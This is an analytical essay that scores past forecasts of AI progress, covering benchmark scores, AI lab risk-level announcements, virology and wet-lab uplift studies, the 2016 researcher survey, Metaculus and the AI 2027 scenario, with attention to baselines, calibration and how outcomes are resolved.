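The three benchmarks alone give averages of 12.2% for the superforecasters and 30.0% for the experts. If each group were a single calibrated forecaster and the three outcomes were independent, the chance of an average this low or lower would be 0.8% for the superforecasters and 12% for the experts. But one strong model can set the record on all three benchmarks. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, they would count as a single observation, and the chances would be roughly 12% and 30%. The superforecasters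 very probably underestimated AI progress, but the evidence that the experts did too is weak.

In July 2022, a model called Minerva raised the record on MATH from 7% to 50%. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was only 55%, while the experts' forecasts were much higher. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have known about Minerva when they made their forecasts, which may explain part of the difference.

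### Two simple algorithms over 38 questions

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which wasn't statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians probably beat the no-change algorithm, although the evidence is weak, but they did not beat the trend-extending one.

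The result doesn't show whether people can forecast AI better than straight-line extrapolation does, because the 38 questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The institute explains that the algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. An invented example shows how such questions can decide the overall result.

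| | 34 other questions | 4 AI questions | All 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-change algorithm, average Brier score | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.093 |
| Participants, average Brier score | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.099 |

The participants did clearly better than the algorithm on AI but worse overall, because they gave slightly higher probabilities to 34 unlikely events.

On MATH, if Metaculus's 94.8% is taken as the outcome, a forecast of no change from Minerva's 50.3% was off by 44.5 points and the experts' median by 14.8. This gives the experts a skill score of 0.67 relative to no change, on one question. A trend forecast for MATH is harder to judge because the record had just jumped 43 points in one step, so the slope depends almost entirely on where the line begins.

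Aggregating forecasts also helps less on AI questions than its average gain suggests, because both groups erred in the same direction on those questions. A median cancels errors that differ from person to person, but it keeps any error that most people share.

The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two other technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Participants also expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least 30 times as much as they actually did. A single figure for accuracy on technology would average these overestimates with the underestimates on AI. Participants' accuracy also had almost no correlation with how much risk they saw by 2100, so it doesn't show whose long-run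 forecasts to believe.

### Five benchmarks one year ahead

The 2025 AI Digest survey asked narrower questions, including five about benchmark scores at the end of the year. Its 421 respondents came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, so they weren't a representative sample. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly.

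OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which changed the record on three of the benchmarks. The last column is 1 − |median − outcome| / |record − outcome|, using the records after that announcement. A RE-Bench score of 1 represents a strong human solution, and the other scores are percentages. Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions.

| Benchmark | Record before o3 | Record after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill against no change |
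|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0 | 71.7 | 88 | 80.9 | 0.23 |
| Cybench | 35 | 35 | 62 | 82 | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | 24.5 | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0 | 24 | 40 | 40.7 | 0.96 |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified looks poor, with a skill of 0.23, although it missed by only 7.1 points, compared with 20 for Cybench. The skill is low mainly because the record had little room to rise, so a forecast of no change would have missed by only 9.2 points. If the no-change baseline uses the record from before o3, the skill rises to 0.73.

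Neither figure is right for the whole group, because the survey's organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after its release, and Epoch AI noticed that some respondents had reasoned from 55%. The median therefore combines forecasts that started from different scores.

FrontierMath has a different inconsistency, which matters less. The 24% starting score came from OpenAI's own test of o3, while the outcome came from Epoch AI's evaluations. The best score Epoch AI had measured for o3 was 18.7%, and starting from that figure raises the skill from 0.96 to 0.97.

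For the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts were off by an average of 10.1 points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 30.3, which gives a pooled skill of 0.67. That mostly shows that the respondents knew scores would rise.

A trend would be a fairer baseline, but fitting one requires dated past scores for each benchmark. FrontierMath had almost none because it was less than two months old when o3 appeared. On RE-Bench, Epoch AI found that respondents who extrapolated earlier progress arrived at different numbers, and it wasn't always clear which data they had used.

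A crude substitute is to assume that the record score closes a fixed share of the gap to 100% each year. This rule is invented for illustration, and the shares below were not chosen in advance.

| Forecast | Average error, four benchmarks | Average error without FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| Survey median | 10.1 | 13.2 |
| One third of the gap closes | 14.3 | 16.2 |
| Half of the gap closes | 12.8 | 9.9 |
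| Two thirds of the gap closes | 12.4 | 5.2 |

The survey beats all three versions, with skill scores between 0.18 and 0.29, but two of the three beat the survey when FrontierMath is excluded. The evidence that these forecasters knew more than a simple rule therefore comes largely from their excellent FrontierMath forecast. That forecast was partly lucky, because the overall median of 40% fell between the low answers given before o3 and the high ones given afterwards.

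Respondents' written explanations help show what went wrong on Cybench. Epoch AI thinks many didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and many expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking benchmark for fear of scrutiny. The second group was really forecasting what companies would publish.

The ranking of individuals doesn't clearly favour either optimists or sceptics about AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than the rest and did slightly worse on the benchmark questions, but the difference in accuracy could easily be luck (p = 0.39).

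### What a median leaves out

The survey's medians alone can't be scored as binned forecasts. With bins 20 points wide, Cybench's outcome of 82% would fall in the top bin. A forecaster with a median of 62% might have put 5% or 30% on that bin, for a log score of −3.00 or −1.20.

The survey did collect some information about spread. Respondents could add 80% intervals, and Epoch AI published how many of these contained the outcome.

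| Benchmark | Valid intervals | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |

Overall, 557 of the 684 intervals (81%) contained the outcome, almost exactly the share expected from calibrated forecasters. But the intervals concern only five outcomes, so the sampling margin is far wider than it would be for 684 independent outcomes. If Cybench had ended at 62% instead of 82%, its coverage would probably have been much higher, and the forecasters as a group would have seemed underconfident. The people who gave intervals may also be unusual, since they were only about four in ten of those who answered each question.

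The intervals limit how surprising the Cybench result could have been to respondents. Any interval that contained the actual score of 82% had an upper end of at least 82%. If respondents left 10% of their probability above the upper end, at least 70% of those who gave intervals thought a score of 82% or more had at least a 10% chance. The median forecast missed by 20 points, but most of these respondents' intervals contained the outcome. The intervals don't provide enough information to calculate a ranked probability score, which requires the probability at every bin edge.

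### Forecasts for the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, has forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2026, so any check so far is provisional. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panellists predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecast as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so the 2026 result will be at least 33%.

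The forecast for 2030 came true about five years early, but the test was very small. A reader commented on the post that the hard set had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, while the best models at the time of the survey had each solved one. A forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. The Wilson interval for five out of 15 runs from 15% to 58%, so GPT-5.2's underlying success rate could have been only slightly above the forecast.

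The panel was forecasting the highest published score, not the underlying rate. When the problem set changes regularly and many models take the test, luck raises the highest score, and a careful forecaster would have allowed for that. Measured against a forecast of no change from the starting score of one in 15, the median expert's skill can be at most about 0.28, and it will fall if the highest score rises further.

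The other forecast concerns METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists predicted the longest such horizon by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, compared with a record of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which already passed the public's median. The experts' median will be too low if the record rises by more than about 10% in the nearly eight months that remained.

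The expert median implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months from April. Cotra forecast faster growth for 2026. She expected METR's longest 50% horizon to grow from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours over the year, doubling about every five months. If the 80% horizon grew at that pace, it would reach 4.6 hours by the end of December. Her forecast may be impossible to settle precisely because METR's tasks can't measure horizons as long as 24 hours, as she noted when she made it.

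The two LEAP questions and the AI Digest survey for 2026 do not yet provide accuracy results, because checks before their deadlines can reveal underestimates but not overestimates.

### Which way the errors ran

The largest errors in this record are underestimates. Scores exceeded the forecast by 38 points on MATH in 2022 and the survey's median by 20 on Cybench, and they have exceeded the expert median by at least 19 on LiveCodeBench Pro. The overestimates are smaller, such as the 7-point error on SWE-bench Verified.

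Even so, forecasters don't always guess too low. In the AI Digest survey, four of the five medians were below the actual outcomes, but two of those four were almost exact. If errors in both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as four to one, in either direction, would happen 37.5% of the time.

The tournament's participants underestimated the score on QuALITY. On a similar Metaculus question, elifland (2022), *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset*, the displayed forecast was 80.6, well above the outcome of 69.7. The two questions may have had different rules, and the Metaculus forecast may be from a later date, so these results don't directly compare the two groups. Any claim that forecasters underestimated QuALITY scores therefore needs to name the question and the date.

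The date of a forecast may explain its error better than the type of forecaster does. The worst underestimate on MATH came before Minerva, and early respondents to the AI Digest survey were far too low on FrontierMath because they answered before o3. Forecasts made shortly after a jump were often closer or too high, including the Metaculus forecast for MATH in 2023 and the later answers on FrontierMath. Perhaps forecasters extrapolate steady progress reasonably well but fail to anticipate sudden jumps, then expect another jump too soon. There are too few cases to establish this, and the superforecasters' final forecasts for MATH were still low even though they came after Minerva.

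In 2022 Steinhardt had the impression that AI experts underestimated progress even more than the Hypermind forecasters did. A year later he found the opposite. He suspected that his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, whereas the newer forecasts were formal and carried a small reward for accuracy. The tournament's experts gave all four AI outcomes a higher probability than its superforecasters did, which is consistent with his later view.

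The percentage scale partly explains why underestimates and overestimates differ in size. When the record is 7%, a forecast can be too low by up to 93 points, but a forecast of 12.7% can be too high by at most 5.7 points, because a best score doesn't fall. A forecast of 95% can be at most five points too low, but it can be too high by much more. Most of these forecasts were made when the record was well below 50%, which left far more room for the result to land above the forecast than below it.

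## The record on risk thresholds and dated milestones

Forecasts of company risk levels and dated milestones can be scored the same way as forecasts of benchmark results, but it is much less clear what the outcomes were. Anyone can look up a benchmark score on a leaderboard. A company's risk level changes only when the company announces it, and nobody officially decides whether a milestone such as "AI can transcribe speech as well as a typical human" has been met.

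### OpenAI's risk levels in 2025

Respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey forecast whether OpenAI would raise each of its four risk levels by the end of 2025. They answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Epoch AI lists the outcomes, which can be used to calculate the Brier scores.

| Risk category | Rise | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
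|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.1600 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.1225 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.4900 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | – |

The average Brier score over the three settled questions is 0.2575, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The log score is also worse, at −0.715 against −0.693. With a threshold of 50%, the forecasters detected two of the three rises, and with a threshold of 25% they detected all three. The false alarm rate can't be calculated because none of the three questions settled no.

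Three questions are too few to say much about the forecasters' accuracy. If their probabilities had been exactly right and the events independent, they would have had a 40% chance of an average score of 0.2575 or worse. The 95% Wilson interval for two hits out of three runs from 21% to 94%. Most of the error comes from the CBRN question, and if that had resolved no, the average score would have been 0.124.

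That question also has the least secure outcome. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the company had by then rated its Deep Research system medium for cybersecurity and its o3-mini model medium for autonomy, so those two questions had already been clearly resolved. The new framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It drops persuasion and the radiological and nuclear parts of CBRN. Epoch AI records CBRN as a yes, which is reasonable because most people worried about the biological part. A strict verifier could have voided the question because the category no longer existed as written. The average over the remaining two questions would then be 0.141, and the forecasters would look clearly better than a coin flip.

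A yes-or-no score also ignores how early the two clean outcomes came. If the chance of a rise had been constant through the year, a 60% chance by the end of December would have meant only about a 26% chance by the end of April. A survey with quarterly bins might have shown that respondents expected these rises later than they came.

### Announcements and capabilities

Metaculus' *OpenAI flags medium AI cybersecurity risk by 2025* is about whether OpenAI will have reported a system with a score of medium or higher before safeguards, and the Metaculus question on autonomy has the same form. Because both questions depend on a report by the developer, a forecaster has to predict what the company will report as well as what its models can do.

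Epoch AI read the respondents' explanations and found mistakes of both kinds. Under OpenAI's old criteria, a model reached the high CBRN level if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat or if it gave people with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a known kind of threat. Many respondents argued that novel threats would be hard to develop, and Epoch AI agrees. But they also doubted that models would help people with little training, and either condition was enough. A forecaster who gives the first condition 10% and the second 25% should forecast between 25% and 35% for the question, depending on how much the two overlap.

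Some respondents also expected OpenAI to play down rising risks. By 2025, companies had a reason to err toward caution instead. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models were dangerous, even though they couldn't prove it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic's description of its decision for Claude Opus 4 as "precautionary and provisional".

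A developer who follows the cost-loss rule will raise a risk level long before the danger is more likely than not, so the probability of an announcement can be much higher than the probability of the capability. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a model will have some dangerous capability by year end. The developer would announce the higher level 95% of the time if it does, and 40% of the time if it doesn't, because the tests are inconclusive. The probability of an announcement is then 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 51%, so a forecaster who answers 20% to a question about the announcement is wrong even if 20% is a good estimate for the capability.

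The CBRN result is decent evidence that forecasters underestimated how soon OpenAI would treat its models as high-risk, but weaker evidence that they underestimated the models' capabilities. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met the criterion in substance, but testing capability forecasts requires an outcome that doesn't depend on the developer's caution. There are two such outcomes in biology, and they support opposite conclusions.

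### A virology test passed years early

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters when language models would reach capabilities that might help somebody cause an epidemic. TIME reported that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. One milestone was a model outperforming the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median respondent expected this after 2030. The institute reported in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* that OpenAI's o3 already matched a top-performing team in April 2025.

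The median date was therefore more than five and a half years too late for a milestone that was at most about four months away when respondents answered. As a rough guide, a respondent whose median was the end of 2030 and who assumed the same chance every month would have given the milestone about a 4% probability of arriving in the first four months. That forecast has a log score of about −3.3, much worse than any score on the OpenAI questions.

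The virologists' low scores may explain part of the error. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that individual virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the matched questions. SecureBio, which developed the test, had expected the experts to do better. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers ran the study comparing models with human teams only after they had seen the forecasts. Respondents were therefore predicting when improving models would match a team score that nobody had yet measured. If the survey had asked for separate forecasts of the model's score and the team's score, a verifier could tell whether respondents underrated the models or overrated the virologists.

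The date of the milestone is also unclear, because April 2025 is only when someone had measured it. SecureBio found that the first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, ten months before the survey began. A respondent asked about that easier milestone would have been forecasting something that had already happened. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat about three quarters of the individual virologists. Whether it could have beaten the best team isn't reported, so the harder milestone may also have been reached before the survey.

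The virology test is one of several milestones in the study, which covered 13 scenarios for what models might be able to do. Most experts expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The institute thinks models have probably also passed a test with long written questions about biological threats. The other milestones are still open, so for those it is only possible so far to find cases where experts underestimated progress.

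The same experts made a forecast that is almost impossible to check. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the top team of virologists. Because o3 had done so, TIME ran a headline that AI could make pandemics five times more likely. That figure is the ratio of the two estimates, and nobody has observed any change in the risk. A year without such an epidemic is 99.7% likely under the lower estimate and 98.5% likely under the higher one, so it shifts the odds between them by just over 1%. Even if conditions never changed, it would take about 250 years without such an epidemic to shift the odds by a factor of 20.

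### A laboratory trial that went the other way

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes forecasts of a trial of practical skill. The research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the language models of summer 2025. Before the results came in, 77 forecasters predicted what percentage of each group would finish all three tasks.

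| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

These forecasts are percentages, so each should be compared with the result, allowing for the size of the trial. The results are consistent with four of 77 novices in the group with models and five of 76 in the other. The Wilson interval for the group with models is 2% to 13%, so the median forecast of 27% was far too high, even allowing for chance. The 12% forecast for the other group lies inside its interval of 3% to 14%.

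Superforecasters came closest on both percentages. It is less clear which group best predicted how much the models would help. The virologists badly overestimated novices, but the medians imply that they expected models to raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The superforecasters were slightly closer on the increase in percentage points. Parry and colleagues describe the order of the groups as robust because it held in more than 75% of bootstrap samples, well short of the usual 95%, and none of their four comparisons between groups was significant at the 5% level.

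The two biology results make it hard to say that experts simply underestimate AI. Models passed a written troubleshooting test years earlier than expected, then gave novices no detectable help in a laboratory trial. SecureBio had cautioned that its test doesn't measure hazard itself and that laboratory studies were still to come. The trial is also evidence about the CBRN question, although it tested models older than GPT-5.2 and used a harmless virus. If someone had asked in 2024 whether a controlled trial of 2025 models would show a clear benefit to novices, the answer would have been no, and a 30% forecast would have scored 0.09 instead of the 0.49 it would score for a yes.

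The forecasters in this study also estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median was 0.3% before they learned the results, and 0.2% among the 65 who answered again afterwards. By then o3 had met the condition under which the earlier panel's median expert had predicted 1.5%. This comparison isn't a strict test, because the two panels had different mixes of people and the later question used a broader definition that included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. It is still a reason to treat the fivefold increase with caution.

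### The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

The oldest large set of dated AI forecasts comes from a 2016 survey by AI Impacts, a research group. Machine learning researchers estimated how many years it would take for each of 32 narrow tasks to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

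In a forum post in February 2023, six and a half years later, an analyst scored the median answers. To allow for that extra year, the analyst checked which tasks the researchers had expected to be feasible within five and a half years. They had expected about nine, and the analyst judged that AI had achieved ten. The forecasts look less accurate in a two-by-two table of the published medians, with a median date inside the five and a half years counting as a "yes", than they do from these totals.

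| | Achieved | Not achieved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date within 5.5 years | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Median date later | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Total | 10 | 22 | 32 |

The four hits were grouping unseen objects, sorting very long lists, answering factual questions and winning at poker. The four false alarms were the video games StarCraft and Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. The six misses included writing Python code, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. The researchers overestimated progress in game playing and robotics and underestimated it in language models, and the two errors nearly cancelled in the total.

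The proportion correct is 22 out of 32, or 69%, the same as answering "no" to every task. The Peirce score is 0.22, and eight "yes" answers assigned at random would include at least four of the ten achievements 19% of the time. Anyone who gave every task a 28% chance would also have expected nine achievements, without knowing which tasks would be achieved.

The analyst reported a Brier score of 0.21. Simulated forecasters did worse, scoring 0.26 with every date stretched by half, 0.29 with every date shortened by a third, and 0.31 with the forecasts shuffled between tasks. But the shuffled score came from a single random draw. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the rounded forecasts would score about 0.27. That is still worse than 0.21, so the researchers probably had some idea of which tasks would come first. Always answering 31%, the share of tasks achieved, would have scored 0.215. Nobody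 knew that share in 2016, but the small difference between 0.215 and 0.21 shows that the researchers' ranking of the tasks added little.

Rounding is one of the disputed choices. The survey gave three points on each curve, and the analyst rounded each forecast down to the nearest point, so a task given a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within seven counted as 10%. The rounded probabilities add up to 6.8 expected achievements, and the analyst thought this penalized the researchers unfairly. Linear interpolation raises the expected total to 9.2 but doesn't improve the Brier score, which comes out at 0.216. Raising the low forecasts helps on tasks that AI achieved and hurts on the others. The forecast for Angry Birds rises from 50% to 80%.

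Judgements about individual tasks matter more. After a reader objected, the analyst reversed two of them, deciding that AI had not beaten the best StarCraft players and that it could explain its own game play. The Brier score worsened from 0.19 to 0.21. The second change caused all of the increase, because the StarCraft forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. Another reversal, on whether a chatbot could get high marks for a high school essay, would have raised the score to 0.24.

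The analyst's 90% interval for the number of tasks achieved was 7 to 15. At 15, the Brier score would be 0.34 if the five extra tasks all came from those rounded to 10%. At 7, it would be 0.14 if the three achievements removed also came from that group. Reasonable disagreement about the outcomes could therefore move the score from good to far worse than the score from answering 50% throughout.

The word "feasible" caused much of the difficulty. Angry Birds counted as a false alarm, but the analyst thought this was mainly because no lab had seriously tried it, so the task may well have been feasible by the survey's definition. Two programming tasks raised the opposite problem. The survey specified exactly what information the system would get, and some people argued that a language model trained on public code had received far more.

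The forecasts also varied with the framing of the question. When asked when there would be a 50% chance of AI writing a top-forty song, the median respondent said ten years, but the median estimate of the chance within ten years was 27.5%. A verifier could score either answer. The ten-year versions fall due in 2026, as do 28 of the 32 median dates, so a new scoring would be much more informative than the first. There is some reason to expect a worse result. The reader who had objected to the StarCraft judgement pointed out that ChatGPT achieved within months several milestones that respondents to a 2022 repeat of the survey had put about five years away. That reader suspected that the 2016 group had been lucky.

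### Metaculus and the "near chance" dispute

Metaculus reviewed every settled question in its AI categories after a critic claimed that its forecasts were "near chance". The critic relied on a Brier score of 0.237 from a small subset of questions. Over all 64 yes-or-no questions, the community's median forecast scored 0.207. Metaculus also scored 88 questions with numerical or date answers, using the continuous ranked probability score on a range rescaled to 0 to 1.

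| Forecast | Brier score, 64 questions | Skill against baseline | Continuous ranked probability score, 88 questions | Skill against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community median | 0.207 | 0.17 | 0.096 | 0.44 |
| Metaculus' weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.27 | 0.103 | 0.40 |
| Baseline (50%, or a flat distribution) | 0.250 | 0 | 0.172 | 0 |

Metaculus argued that a score of 0.207 is compatible with perfect calibration, because a simulated forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right for these questions would have scored worse nearly a quarter of the time. This fairly answers the view that a good forecaster must score close to zero. It doesn't refute the criticism that Metaculus's forecasts showed little skill, which is separate from calibration.

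The review compares the forecasts only with 50% and does not give the share of questions that resolved yes, so the published averages cannot settle the dispute. Always forecasting the base rate would match the community's score of 0.207 if that rate were about 29% or 71%. If the outcomes were more lopsided than that, someone who knew only the base rate would have beaten the community. If they were close to even, the community's skill of 0.17 is real but modest.

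The result for numerical questions looks stronger. When Metaculus resampled the questions, fewer than one resample in a thousand scored as badly as the baseline. But the baseline is a flat distribution, which is easy to beat, and the resampling treats related questions as independent.

The weighted forecast gives more influence to people with good records and then makes the combined result more confident. This helped on yes-or-no questions but hurt slightly on numerical ones. In reply to a reader, one of the reviewers explained that the community was already overconfident on the worst numerical questions, so making its forecast more confident worsened those misses, especially under the log score. An adjustment tuned on one type of question may not work on another.

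The review is also a limited record of milestone forecasting because its questions cover funding, legislation, company strategy and the popularity of research fields as well as capabilities.

### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and progress then surges. The AI Futures Project, whose researchers wrote it, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that actual progress was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Such a figure is usually actual progress divided by the progress predicted for the same period. At that pace, with steady growth, a measure takes twelve months to reach the level the scenario predicted after about eight.

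Growth as a percentage of the forecast pace depends on the scale and the starting point. The 2025 AI Digest survey gave the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion. The median forecast for the end of the year was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Revenue therefore grew at 227% of the forecast pace in dollars, or 152% in doublings, which suit steady growth better. The $4.7 billion was out of date. Epoch AI estimates about $6.4 billion for the end of 2024, and starting from there raises the two figures to 250% and 170%.

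Averaging over several measures can hide large errors. The same respondents predicted that the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem would rise from about 0.45% to 2%. It rose to 0.625%, or 11% of the forecast pace. The average of 227% and 11% is 119%, which makes the forecasts look only slightly too cautious, even though one prediction was about half the outcome and the other was more than three times the outcome.

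A comment on the AI Futures Project's blog shows that the choice of measures to average is open to dispute. The reader thought 65% too low for commercial growth, given the latest valuations and revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic, but also distrusted the coding benchmarks. METR had found that maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests, which cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's implied time horizon from about 50 minutes to about eight. A correction of that size, more than two and a half doublings, matters for predicting when models will reach a particular horizon, but it would not change the growth rate if it applied equally to every model.

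The pace figure is still useful because it summarizes whether the world is running ahead of a scenario or behind it, which is what most readers of *AI 2027* want to know. But it doesn't score probabilities, because the scenario describes one path without saying how likely it is. Someone who thought the path 5% likely would get the same 65% as someone who thought it 90% likely. A higher figure isn't better either, since a pace of 150% is no more accurate than one of 50%.

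The scenario would need a probability distribution over the pace itself to be verifiable in the stricter sense. Suppose its writers had assigned probabilities of 10% to a pace below 50%, 30% to 50–80%, 35% to 80–120% and 25% to a pace above 120%. The outcome of 65% would fall in the second bin, for a log score of −1.20, slightly better than the −1.39 for equal probabilities. The ranked probability score would be 0.43, slightly worse than the 0.375 for equal probabilities, because the forecast put 60% on the two faster bins.

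Using the pace to correct the scenario's later dates, so that an event predicted for two years ahead arrives after 2/0.65, or about three, assumes a constant shortfall. But the scenario's central claim is that progress speeds up once AI does the research. A delay in reaching that point postpones everything after it, and if the point never comes, the later dates can't be corrected at all. The forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) come instead from a model whose original version used METR's time horizons to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The update moved those dates slightly earlier. The forecasts are still unresolved, and a revision by the forecasters isn't evidence about their accuracy.

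### Thresholds still open in 2026

According to the AI Futures Project, the 2026 edition of the AI Digest survey covers benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion. The listed topics don't include risk levels, so the short series of forecasts about OpenAI's categories has no obvious continuation there. The forecasts in Parry and colleagues' study could be checked if Active Site's trial were repeated with new models. The forecasters expected 7% of novices with access to those models to finish the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

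Governments can declare thresholds too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

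The institute ruled that the order didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models. The ruling follows the written criterion, and a tolerance window for dates wouldn't change it, because the order was the wrong kind of action. If the order had counted, the outcome would have fallen in the earliest quarter of the experts' forecast, only days after they gave it. A verifier has to leave the question open, even though a reader who wants to know when governments will start to intervene may reasonably feel that they already have.
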